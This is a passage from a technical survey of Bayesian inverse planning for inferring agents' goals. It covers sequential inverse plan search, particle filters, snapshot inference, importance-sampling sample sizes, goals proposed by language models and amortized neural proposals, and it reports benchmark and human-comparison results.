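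The other kind of change keeps the goal but revises the plan, replanning from a time close to when the particle's path diverged from the observed one. Particle B diverged at the first step, so its new plan for the key would probably start with a step west. The acceptance rule again corrects for how the proposal chose the time and the plan.

Both changes take extra planning, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found them hard to tune. They used rejuvenation with 30 particles per goal for their demonstrations of badly planned behavior. They turned it off for the timed experiments because they had found that 10 particles per goal worked well without it when the observer's model of the agent had the right settings.

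### Speed and accuracy in four domains

The main experiments compared SIPS with exact Bayesian inference over policies computed by value iteration, in four domains. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems and has to open doors on the way with keys that each work only once. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on up to 10 servers.

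Most of these state spaces are too large for full sweeps, so the baseline updated randomly chosen states, 250,000 times in every domain except Taxi, where 10,000 updates were enough. A second baseline, the oracle, used the test trajectories in advance and updated only the states in them. No observer could do this in practice, since it requires knowing where the agent will go, but it gives an idea of what value iteration could achieve if it updated only the relevant states.

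The table gives the average time per observed step, including the initial planning, and the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory.

| Domain | States | Goals | SIPS | Value iteration | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 3 | 2.55 s, 67% | 0.16 s, 92% | 0.12 s, 86% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | about 10⁵ | 3 | 0.86 s, 74% | 154 s, 33% | 7.01 s, 80% |
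| Block Words | about 10⁵ | 5 | 4.15 s, 91% | 63.6 s, 56% | 2.12 s, 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | about 10³⁰ | 20 | 28.0 s, 87% | 1,069 s, 5% | 6.00 s, 100% |

In Taxi, value iteration was faster and, by this point in the trajectory, more accurate. Taxi has only 125 states, so SIPS can save little computation. After a quarter of the steps, however, SIPS was more accurate, ranking the right goal first in 53 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for value iteration.

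In Doors, Keys and Gems and in Intrusion Detection, value iteration was much slower than SIPS and its answers were no better than chance (one in three and one in 20). It had not converged, and preliminary runs with a million updates were hardly any better. These results therefore don't show how much accuracy SIPS loses compared with an exact calculation that had converged.

The oracle ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains and took less time in three of them. But SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher probability, such as 0.87 versus 0.53 in Intrusion Detection. Under SIPS's model, a few steps can be strong evidence that the agent has formed a particular plan, whereas a Boltzmann observer assumes the agent could make a mistake at every step.

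The differences in running time also partly reflect differences in software and hardware. SIPS ran in Julia on a 1.9 GHz processor, and the baselines ran in Python on a 2.9 GHz one. Counting the states each method visited removes this effect. In Doors, Keys and Gems, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and value iteration visited 250,000, which is about 120 times as many, while its running time was 180 times as long. In Intrusion Detection, SIPS visited about 13,300 states. Value iteration visited 19 times as many and took 38 times as long.

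The methods also differ in when they do their computation, which the averages do not show. In Doors, Keys and Gems, value iteration spent 3,326 seconds before the first observation and then 0.12 seconds on each step. SIPS spent 3.3 seconds before the first observation and then 0.70 seconds on each step. At these rates, value iteration would match SIPS's total time after about 5,700 observed steps, but the trajectories had only roughly 20. Planning everything in advance might therefore take less time overall if an observer watched agents in the same unaltered maze for much longer.

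The supplement also compares SIPS with the approach of Ramírez and Geffner, a baseline that computed an optimal plan for every goal after every step, using the same A* code and machine. On the trajectories with planning mistakes, the baseline ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS after three quarters of the steps in every domain: 100 percent against 67 in Taxi, 83 against 70 in Doors, Keys and Gems, 100 against 97 in Block Words, and 100 against 80 in Intrusion Detection.

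Computing full plans was slower than sequential inverse plan search (SIPS) in every domain tested. The average time per step was 39 seconds against 4.4 for SIPS in Block Words, and 330 seconds against 27 in Intrusion Detection. An observer who can wait five minutes between steps would do better with the full plans. SIPS is useful when the observer needs an answer sooner, or when the agent may make a mistake that it can't undo.

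### Backtracking and failed plans

The demonstrations included mistakes of this kind. In one maze, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door, and then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. Until it turns back, the agent seems to want the yellow gem. SIPS moved most of the probability to the blue gem soon after the turn. The oracle still gave the yellow gem the highest probability, because under the Boltzmann model an agent that wants the yellow gem may well wander back a few cells by accident.

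In another maze, the agent walks past two keys that it needs and uses its only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem. It then can't reach any gem. An agent with a small search budget is likely to make this mistake, because the first door leads to states that look close to the gem. SIPS had already inferred that the blue gem was the goal when the agent turned toward the door. The oracle gave the red gem the highest probability throughout the later part of the trajectory, and its probabilities stopped changing once no gem was within reach. The plan-recognition baseline ended with equal probabilities for all three gems.

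A pilot study compared these inferences with people's judgments. Participants watched ten trajectories, six with clear mistakes, and rated the three gems every six steps. Their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with SIPS and at 0.51 with the oracle. The study was very small, with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. It also tested whether SIPS reasons like people, not whether its inferences are correct, although the blue gem was the agent's true goal in both of these mazes.

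### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

SIPS assumes a particular budget, noise level and heuristic, but a real agent may use different ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the effect of such mismatches by generating behavior in various ways while the observer kept its usual settings. When the settings matched, SIPS ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory in 73 percent of cases in Doors, Keys and Gems and 87 percent in Block Words.

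The figure was 80 percent in both domains for agents that always took an optimal route. For five people who solved the puzzles by hand, it was 79 percent in one domain and 73 percent in the other, well above the chance levels of 33 and 20 percent. The inference can therefore still work when the assumption of limited planning is wrong in detail.

Behavior that is better planned than the observer expects may be easier to interpret. In Doors, Keys and Gems, the observer assumed that agents used Manhattan distance, and its accuracy rose from 73 to 90 percent when the agents used the true distance through the maze instead. Agents that planned less than expected were harder to interpret. Lowering their q from 0.95 to 0.8, which cuts the average budget from 38 states to 8, reduced accuracy to 53 percent.

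The worst result came from Block Words, where the observer assumed the agents used a fairly informative heuristic that adds up the estimated cost of each goal condition. When the agents instead used one that only counts unmet conditions, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent.

Most of this drop comes from the agents' almost random behavior rather than from the observer's wrong assumption. The agents used the counting heuristic, which guides a search so poorly that even an observer who correctly assumed it got only 37 percent right. The reverse test is better evidence that the assumption matters, because its agents used the informative heuristic and behaved sensibly. In the supplement's runs, an observer who assumed the same heuristic got 77 percent right, and one who assumed the counting heuristic got 33 percent.

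### Updating estimates instead of sampling plans

When plans are random, the observer needs several particles per goal to cover the different plans an agent might form. Later versions of SIPS avoid this by making the search deterministic and moving the randomness back to the choice of actions. The agent again follows a Boltzmann policy, but one that uses cost estimates from a limited search instead of the true costs. Each goal then has a single policy at each step, so one hypothesis per goal is enough.

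The estimates come from real-time heuristic search, which explores states near the agent's current state until it has used its budget of B iterations, then uses the results to improve the heuristic for those states. When the agent moves, the next search starts from the improved values. With G goals and T observed steps, there are at most G × T searches of B iterations each, so the algorithm takes O(GBT) iterations in total. If the observer considers every possible goal, the inference is exact for an agent that plans in this limited way.

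On the original grid, the observer can search from each of the three cells next to S, using Manhattan distance as the initial heuristic. The initial estimate from each cell is 3 moves to the key. After exploring two cells, each search shows that the remaining distance is at least 5 moves. Adding the first move gives an estimate of 6 moves in every direction, so the policy assigns each direction a probability of one third.

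With a limit of six cells, the searches from the east and south show that the remaining distance is at least 7. The estimated path lengths now equal the true ones, 6 going west and 8 going east or south, and the probability of going west is 0.787.

The budget therefore affects what the observer concludes. No wall blocks the way to the cup, so Manhattan distance is correct and an agent heading there goes west with probability 0.468 under either budget. After one step west, the posterior probability of the key is 0.63 with a budget of six cells but 0.42 with a budget of two, so under the smaller budget the step counts as evidence for the cup. That conclusion would be right for an agent that looks only two cells ahead, but not for one that knows the way to the gap.

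Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant on this method. It infers a person's goal in a maze or a simulated home from their actions and an instruction, such as a request for a key, and then helps them. The maze had four possible gems and the home had 6 to 12 possible tasks, so the assistant could consider all of them and avoid the random variation of a particle filter. The researchers note that this approach stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands to list.

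The search budget was hard to set in the maze, where the assistant had to plan for two agents at once. An appendix to the paper's preprint describes searches of up to 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) states from each neighboring state. High budgets caused unpredictable delays, and low budgets made the cost estimates unstable.

Exact inference also can't reliably identify a goal from uninformative behavior. The researchers designed many of the maze problems so that the person's actions left the goal ambiguous. The method gave the true gem an average probability of 0.31 from the actions alone, barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess. When it also used the instruction, the average rose to 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human participants.

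When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modeled how people interpret behavior in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, larger search budgets generally brought the model closer to people's guesses. They tested budgets from 5 to 500 iterations on a word-guessing version of Block Words and chose 100, with a new search every second step, to keep the running time reasonable.

### Inferring a goal from one snapshot

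SIPS needs to see the agent move. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, consider an observer who sees only a single snapshot of the agent, which means that the observer also has to work out how the agent might have got there. The likelihood of a snapshot x is

P(x | g) = Σ P(start) × P(path | start, g) / (number of states on the path)

where the sum runs over all starting points and all paths to the goal that pass through x. The division expresses the assumption that somebody could have taken the snapshot at any moment of the trip with equal probability.

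Suppose the observer knows that the agent started at S and sees it in the cell below the western gap. The direct route to the key has seven states, counting both ends, and an agent that wants the key takes the two steps to this cell with probability 0.787². The route to the cup through this cell has four states, and an agent that wants the cup takes the same two steps with probability 0.468². Ignoring detours, the likelihoods are 0.787²/7 = 0.088 for the key and 0.468²/4 = 0.055 for the cup, so the key has a posterior probability of 0.62. The posterior was 0.74 when the observer watched both steps. Seeing the agent only in this cell is weaker evidence for the key because the trip to the key is longer, so the agent spends a smaller share of it in this cell.

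When the starting point is unknown, the number of possible paths becomes very large. An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated complete trips from random starting points and discarded every trip that missed the observed state. On a 7×7 grid with two possible starting points, they simulated over 300,000 trips per goal.

Chandra and colleagues start from the snapshot instead, which guarantees that every sampled path passes through it. They simulate the agent forward to the goal and trace its past backward, one state at a time. The idea comes from computer graphics, where rendering programs follow rays of light backward from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera.

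In the backward half, the algorithm picks a previous state at each step, favoring those from which the agent would probably have moved to the present one. It then multiplies the sample by an importance weight so that this preference doesn't bias the estimate. If the algorithm chose a previous state with probability 0.8 and the agent had probability 0.4 of moving from there to the present state, the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

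The algorithm also has to decide when to stop extending a path backward. At each step it ends the path with a fixed probability, such as 0.1. If the path continues, the algorithm in that case divides its weight by 0.9 to make up for the paths it cut off. It can also simulate some trips forward from likely starting points, store them, and join a backward path to a stored trip where the two meet. This helps when only a few places are possible starting points, such as the red houses in a city.

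Planning is still necessary, because the probability of every move depends on the distance to the goal. The algorithm finds this distance by running A* backward from the goal. Since every search for a given goal starts from that goal, the algorithm can keep the distances it has found and extend the search only when a path reaches a new state.

With these changes, Chandra and colleagues report results of comparable quality from 10 samples per goal, a 30,000-fold reduction. But this factor compares the number of samples each group chose to use, and the older method didn't always need so many. In a test on the grid with two starting points, Chandra and colleagues also ran the older method with 10 samples. Its answers differed from the reference posterior by 0.063 on average, on a scale where 0 means two distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The new method's error was 0.026,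 less than half as large.

The advantage was clearer on harder problems. In puzzles with keys and doors, the new method's error with 10 samples was between 0.11 and 0.16, against roughly 0.4 for the older one. When the task was to guess an unfinished word from a few stacked blocks, the older method had an error of 0.985 because it often found no usable path. The new method's error was 0.36, so 10 samples were not really enough there either. These errors were measured against the new method's own answer with 1,000 samples. The new method's inferences also correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 participants.

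The method still evaluates every goal separately, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of goals. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling the goals as well, but had not yet tried this.

### Later speed and scale

SIPS has become much faster since 2020. Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Research Statement*, reports 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and 13.3 milliseconds per step in a gem puzzle. The 2020 paper reported 0.86 seconds per step for its own gem puzzles. Zhi-Xuan wrote faster planning software in the meantime, which probably explains much of the difference.

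Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, reports that SIPS runs faster than real time, handles hundreds of possible goals, and still works when people make mistakes because they planned too little. Hundreds of goals is far more than the 20 in Intrusion Detection, but fewer than the 1,023 in the earlier example with ten collectable items.

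## What can be done when there are too many possible goals to list?

Sequential inverse plan search reduces the planning needed for each goal, but an observer who gives every goal at least one hypothesis still does work in proportion to the number of goals. The grid with 20 collectable items had 1,048,575 possible goals. At 100 search iterations per goal, judging one observed step would take about 105 million iterations. Adding one more item would double that total, which would cancel out the effect of halving the iterations per goal.

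A particle filter can avoid listing every goal by keeping only N hypotheses, where N is much smaller than the number of goals. The amount of planning then depends mainly on N. But most goals have no particle, and the true goal may be among them. Reweighting and resampling can't add a missing goal, because they only change the weights and the number of copies of goals the filter already has.

### The chance of missing the true goal

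Suppose there are 800 possible goals and the observer draws ten uniformly at random. A single draw misses the true goal with probability 799/800, so all ten miss it with probability (799/800)¹⁰ = 0.988. The observer has the true goal among its hypotheses only about 1 percent of the time.

The observer can do better with a well-chosen proposal, which is the distribution from which it draws new hypotheses before weighting them. If the proposal gives the true goal probability q, then

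P(true goal included) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each draw has a probability q = 0.2 of being the true goal, the probability that ten draws include it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Drawing uniformly from all 800 goals would take about 1,780 draws to reach the same probability, because random draws often repeat a goal. Listing all 800 would take less work. Sampling therefore saves computation only when the proposal is much better than chance.

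### Guessing the goal from what the agent has finished

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose possible goals based on the subgoals that the agent has already achieved. Somebody who has boiled a kettle may be making tea, and somebody who has stacked the letters "ink" may be spelling "pink" or "drink". An observer who knows which subgoals tend to occur together can make such guesses almost instantly, without planning, and then use planning to check them.

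Their algorithm, open-ended sequential inverse plan search, extends the particle filter from the previous section. After each observed action it goes through six steps:

1. Draw N new goals from the proposal, using the present state and the latest action.
2. For each new goal, simulate the policy of an agent that had this goal from the very first step.
3. Give each new goal an importance weight: its prior probability times the probability of all the actions so far, divided by the probability that the proposal gave it.
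4. Update the policies of the older goals and multiply their weights by the probability of the latest action.
5. Resample the combined collection down to N particles.
6. Merge particles with the same goal by adding up their weights.

The division in step 3 stops the proposal from counting as evidence. For example, a tower of blocks might already spell "ink", with *p* and *d* free on the table and a *t* on top of an *r*. The agent lifts the *t* off the *r* and puts it on the *p*. An agent spelling "drink" has to move the *t* to reach the *r*, and the *p* is as good a place for it as the table. For an agent spelling "pink", lifting the *t* wastes time, and putting it on the *p* is worse because the agent has to take it off again.

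The table uses the Boltzmann policy with β = 1 and counts lifting a block as one action and placing it as another. The two words have equal priors, so the priors cancel. The proposal completes the tower, giving "pink" probability 0.4 and "drink" 0.1.

| Goal | Probability of lifting *t* | Probability of putting it on *p* | Likelihood | Proposal | Likelihood ÷ proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink | 0.096 | 0.041 | 0.0040 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
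| drink | 0.711 | 0.416 | 0.296 | 0.1 | 2.96 |

Each "drink" particle gets about 297 times the weight of a "pink" particle. But the proposal draws "pink" four times as often, so on average the total weight of "drink" is 74 times that of "pink". Exact inference would give the same ratio, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the weights were not divided by the proposal probabilities, the total for "drink" would be only 19 times that for "pink".

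The experiments used a somewhat more careful proposal, based on a statistical model of which letters follow each other in English words. If the letters in the tower that the agent had just added to looked like part of a word, the proposal tried to complete that tower. Otherwise, it checked whether the agent had moved a block to reach one underneath, and tried to build a word with the uncovered block. If that also failed, it picked a tower at random.

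This makes the division harder, because several towers can lead to the same word. The algorithm divides by the probability of the word given the tower it happened to choose, without adding up all the possibilities. The resulting weights are too large in some runs and too small in others, but right on average.

### The cost of late guesses

A goal that enters at step 50 has to account for all 50 actions, so the algorithm must simulate its policy from the beginning. With N new goals at every step, the number of policy updates for new goals over T steps is

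N × (1 + 2 + … + T) = N × T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. For ten new goals per step, this comes to 550 updates over ten steps and 50,500 over 100 steps. Exact inference over 807 words would need 8,070 and 80,700. The advantage shrinks from a factor of about 15 to less than 2, and after roughly 160 steps the filter would do more work than exact inference.

In practice the running time is closer to linear, because the proposal keeps generating the same words and the algorithm can reuse its earlier results for them. If it stores every result, it never does more planning than exact inference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention a variant that discards old observations, which guarantees linear time but loses any information those observations gave about the goal.

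### People, exact inference and guessing in Block Words

The study tested the algorithm on 16 scenarios of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell (145 to 807 words). A hundred participants each watched eight scenarios, which paused periodically so they could add or delete guesses. The researchers compared these guesses with open-ended search using 2 to 50 particles, with exact inference over all the words, and with the proposal alone, which generates words without checking them by planning.

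The similarity score is the overlap between two sets of probabilities divided by their union, so identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two random halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other. Open-ended search matched people best when it used just two particles, scoring 0.35, and it stayed near 0.34 with more. Exact inference scored 0.31, and pure guessing scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The differences between models are small, and no model matched people as well as people matched each other.

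The next table shows how much computation each method needed on a laptop. Accuracy here means the average probability that a method assigned to the true word, including at early points when nobody could have known it. The last column shows how much that probability varied between runs.

| Method | Seconds per action | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
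| Open-ended search, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended search, 10 particles | 0.26 | 0.178 | 0.095 |
| Open-ended search, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Guessing only, 50 samples | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

Extra particles made the answers more stable but not more accurate on average. With two particles, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so a single run gives little information about the probability of the true word. Switching to a better planner helped more. With A* search and replanning at every step, accuracy rose to 0.204 with 20 particles, at 2.1 seconds per action. Exact inference with the same planner reached 0.186 and took 38 seconds.

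The approximation was able to beat exact inference because exact inference gives the correct posterior only for the assumed model, and the researchers had chosen the model's settings to match people's guesses rather than to find the right word. The approximation favors words that complete the latest tower, and this bias probably suited the scenarios.

The researchers designed four kinds of scenario to show how the methods differ. In the first, the agent stacked a word roughly in order. In the second, its actions made an obvious guess irrational, as with "pink" above. The third, garden-path scenarios, began with actions that suggested the wrong word, and the fourth had uncommon words as goals. The table shows the accuracy for each kind, with 50 particles or samples.

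| Scenario | People | Exact inference | Open-ended search | Guessing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word stacked in order | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.176 | 0.144 |
| Obvious guess irrational | 0.179 | 0.194 | 0.213 | 0.143 |
| Garden path | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.148 | 0.142 |
| Uncommon word | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.117 |

Checking guesses by planning mattered most when the obvious guess was irrational. In one scenario, an agent spelling "stake" put an *m* on top of an *f*. After that move, people and both planning methods rated "make" and "fake" as less likely than "take", but the guessing method did not.

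In garden-path scenarios, where the first moves suggest the wrong goal, planning hardly helped. With 5, 10 or 20 samples, guessing alone was slightly more accurate than open-ended search. In one scenario, the goal was "mother", but the first moves suggested "atom" or "custom". Participants kept favoring those words after later moves pointed elsewhere, and so did open-ended search with two particles. The guessing method switched at once because it doesn't store its earlier guesses. With more particles, open-ended search tends to recover from the early guesses because it proposes new goals at every step.

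(The comparison with people may understate how long they hold on to a guess. The researchers excluded 175 of 800 responses because the participants hadn't followed the instructions, and in 139 of these the participant had added guesses without ever removing any.)

In a scenario that made "jump" and "hump" look likely, most participants didn't think of the goal, "chump", until the final step. Open-ended search with two particles missed it too. Because exact inference had "chump" on its list of goals, it gave the word a noticeable probability two actions earlier, even though "chump" had a lower prior than its rivals.

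### How many samples are enough?

Importance sampling has a general theory of how bad a proposal can be before the method stops working. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior P from the proposal Q:

D = Σ_g P(g) · ln(P(g)/Q(g))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the proposal rarely draws goals that are probable under the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the estimate will probably be accurate with far more than e^D samples and inaccurate with far fewer, provided that the logarithm of the weight doesn't vary much around its average under the posterior.

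If the observed actions leave only one plausible goal, then D = ln(1/q) and e^D = 1/q. The theorem therefore gives 5 samples for the proposal with q = 0.2 and 800 for uniform draws, which matches the earlier arithmetic. Sampling starts to work at these sizes, but an observer who draws exactly 1/q samples still misses the goal about a third of the time. Cutting the miss rate to about 5 percent takes three times as many samples.

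The number of samples an observer needs can grow exponentially with the number of parts in a goal. Suppose a goal is a set of items, and the observer uses a proposal distribution to guess whether the agent wants each of ten items. If each guess is right with probability 0.5, the whole set is right with probability 0.5¹⁰, and the observer needs about 1,024 samples. For 20 items, the observer needs about a million, which is as many as there are possible sets. If each guess is right with probability 0.9, the observer needs only about 3 samples for ten items and 8 for 20. Small improvements in guessing each part can therefore save far more computation than a faster planner could.

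The threshold e^D can be too low when the proposal is good for some goals and bad for others. For example, suppose the posterior is split evenly between two goals, to which the proposal gives probabilities 0.2 and 0.001. Then e^D is about 35, but 35 draws would miss the second goal 97 percent of the time. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact condition that covers such cases. The number of samples must be large compared with the importance weight of nearly every hypothesis drawn from the posterior. The second goal has a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500, so the observer needs well over 500 samples.

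Accuracy may also improve slowly beyond the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem to derive an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The actual error may fall faster, since Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to make their bounds tight.

A more practical difficulty is that the observer may not notice the failure. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, one of 800 goals has a posterior probability of just over one half, and the other 799 share the rest equally. Ten draws from a uniform proposal will miss the most probable goal 98.8 percent of the time, and all ten particles will then have equal weights. Because the effective sample size depends only on the weights of the goals drawn, it will be 10, the best possible value, even though the observer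 has missed half of the total probability.

Open-ended search has one advantage over this, because it draws new goals after every action. If the proposal gives the true goal a probability of 0.05 each time, ten draws at each of ten steps will include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Redrawing helps only if the proposal gives the true goal a reasonable chance at some step, and for "chump" it did so only at the very end.

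Inverse planning can also partly make up for a weak proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried a cruder proposal that completed a random tower and ignored the latest action. Its accuracy alone was about 0.07, half that of the better proposal. With inverse planning to check the guesses, its accuracy rose to 0.16 for five or more particles, close to the better proposal's 0.16 to 0.18. With two particles it reached 0.115, against 0.153 for the better proposal. A poor proposal therefore lowers accuracy most when the observer uses few particles.

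### Language models as a source of goals

Statistics about English spelling help with guessing words, but not with inferring someone's goals in a kitchen. A neural network can learn proposals for a particular environment from examples, as the next section explains. Large language models are a more general source of proposals because their training text describes what people do in a very wide range of situations. They can suggest goals that no programmer listed in advance. Current systems differ in how they use these suggestions, particularly in whether a planner checks them.

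Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, still use a planner. Their robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task, such as sorting blocks into bowls, and must then do the same task with different objects in a different arrangement. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposes explanations of the demonstrations, written as short computer programs. Each program takes a description of a scene and returns goals, an order for them, and constraints such as keeping a mug upright.

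The planner then tests each program. It rejects a program if the demonstration doesn't satisfy the goals and constraints that the program returns. It looks for other strategies that would have achieved the same goals, because a detour is evidence of a hidden subgoal only if a more direct route was available. It also checks how specific the explanation is. For example, if very few of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster keep the mug upright, a demonstration that does so strongly supports the upright constraint. The vision-language model then uses the scores to propose improved programs for the next round.

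On a simulated benchmark of 35 tasks, the researchers compared this method with one in which the vision-language model revised its own explanations without scores from a planner. They tested the resulting programs in new scenes.

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Without planner scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
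| Tasks with added conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations helped much more when a planner scored the proposed explanations against them. With these scores, the correct program was among the top five about as often as people's single best explanation was correct. The proposals therefore often included the correct program even when another program ranked first.

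On a real robot arm, the method recovered the intended task in three of four cases. With three demonstrations, the planned behavior succeeded in 57 percent of new scenes, compared with 10 percent without planner scores. Four tasks is a small sample, but the difference is large and consistent with the simulation results.

The procedure is not importance sampling in the strict sense, as Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge, because the weights don't correct for how likely the model was to propose each program. They only rank the proposed programs against each other and don't account for explanations that the model never proposed. The robot also acts only on the best program and discards the others, although one of them might be right in a different scene.

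Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, remove the planner. Their method, thought-tracing, follows a person through a written story with four hypotheses in plain English about what the person is thinking. A language model writes the hypotheses and rates how well each one explains the next action, using six options from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program turns these ratings into weights and resamples the hypotheses when the effective sample size is low. If the hypotheses become too similar, the language model paraphrases them, which varies the wording but doesn't add a missing goal.

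Thought-tracing was better at following beliefs than at finding goals. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy from 59.5 to 76.0 percent on a test about what people in a story believe. Another test, which takes place in a household, also asked which object a person was looking for. On these goal questions, thought-tracing without additional step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four language models.

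| Language model | Goal questions, model alone | With thought-tracing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.8% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.7% | 29.6% |

Adding step-by-step reasoning to thought-tracing improved all four results, but Llama still did worse than it had alone. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge actions better. But even with a newer model, when the same model proposes a goal and rates how well it explains an action, a misunderstanding of the situation can affect both judgments in the same way. A planner with a correct map would catch some of these errors because it works out the alternatives independently.

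*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to supply the possible goals, their prior probabilities, the actions an agent might take and the probability of each action. A program can then combine the probabilities using Bayes' rule. This calculation is explicit, but no separate planner checks the probabilities it uses.

Robots that help a person in real time have less time for planning. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a particle filter for shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps. A language model uses a description of the scene to generate possible goals, such as opening the oven. After the person has opened it, the model may generate the goal of putting food inside.

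The system also decides how many goals to keep. It asks the language model for many independent suggestions and groups those that mean the same thing. If n is the number of suggestions so far and f₁ is the number of goals suggested exactly once, it estimates the coverage as

C = 1 − f₁/n

and stops when C reaches 0.95. With 20 suggestions, this allows one goal that came up only once. The formula estimates the chance that the model's next suggestion would repeat an earlier one. It doesn't estimate the chance that the person's goal is on the list. A model that suggests "open the oven" 20 times in a row has a coverage of 1, even if the person wants to clean a plate.

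This system compares goals without a planner. For each goal, the robot has a short program, written by the language model, that produces the next movement toward that goal. A goal gains weight when this movement points in the same direction as the joystick. If the robot has no program for a goal, it assumes a straight line to the object. The programs can handle some of what a planner would, such as lining up with a door handle. But the system doesn't check whether they follow a sensible route, so a bad program can make the true goal look unlikely.

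Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks. It inferred their goals more accurately than CASPER, an earlier assistant that also uses a language model with vision, and 11 of the 12 preferred it to the three alternatives. People succeeded about as often and took about as long with the system as when steering the arm unaided, but they spent less time on the joystick. On tasks that were new to the robot, success reached 100 percent by the third attempt. Participants repeated these tasks only with the new system, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice.

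Fu and colleagues also guarded against missed goals. If the joystick points away from the movement for every goal on the list, the robot stops assisting, returns full control to the person and asks the language model for new suggestions. An observer with a planner could apply a similar test by checking whether the latest actions are improbable under all of its particles. Neither test catches a wrong goal that leads in the same direction as the right one. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that addresses missed goals by asking the person a question when the information it expects to gain is worth the interruption.

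## What is saved when a neural network proposes goals and a planner checks them?

A neural network can learn to propose goals in any environment where a computer can simulate agents. This recognition network takes observed behavior as input and returns a probability for every goal. Running it takes very little computation, and the observer then plans only for the goals it proposes. But the network must first be trained on simulated agents, which also have to plan.

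### Spending computation in advance

Amortization means doing computation once, during training, so that each later inference requires little. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrast it with "memoryless" algorithms, which solve every query from scratch, even one they have solved before. Sequential inverse plan search is memoryless in this sense, because inferring one agent's goals does not reduce the planning needed for the next agent.

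Gershman and Goodman found signs that people reuse earlier inferences. They told 146 participants that an enemy was bribing military officers, and asked whether particular officers would defect, given what others had done. One hard question contained an easier one. When participants answered the easier question first, their answers helped predict those they gave to the hard one (a correlation of 0.28). In the opposite order, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, answering the easier question first also made people faster.

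*Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) described algorithms that do extra computation at the start so that they can answer many later questions quickly. *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Le, Baydin and Wood, 2016) did this with neural networks. A person writes a program that simulates data, and a network trained on the simulations proposes explanations for real data. One example was solving captchas, the images of distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. After training on about 16 million simulated images, the network solved a captcha in less than a tenth of a second, while an earlier method that started afresh for each image took minutes.

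### Training on simulated agents

For inverse planning, each round of training has four steps:

1. Choose an environment and draw a goal g from the prior.
2. Plan for that goal and simulate an agent's behavior x.
3. Give the network x and the map, but not the goal. It returns a probability q(g′ | x) for every possible goal g′.
4. Adjust the network to make −ln q(g | x) smaller, which raises the probability it gives to the agent's actual goal.

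These steps never compute a posterior, yet they train the network to approximate one. The aim of training is to make the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the network's output as small as possible, averaged over the behavior the observer might see:

E_x [ Σ_g P(g | x) · ln( P(g | x) / q(g | x) ) ]

The outer average weights each behavior by P(x), and the sum weights each goal by P(g | x). The product of these weights is P(g, x), the probability of the goal and the behavior occurring together. The expression is therefore an average over pairs, and the logarithm splits it into two terms:

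E_(g,x) [ ln P(g | x) ] − E_(g,x) [ ln q(g | x) ]

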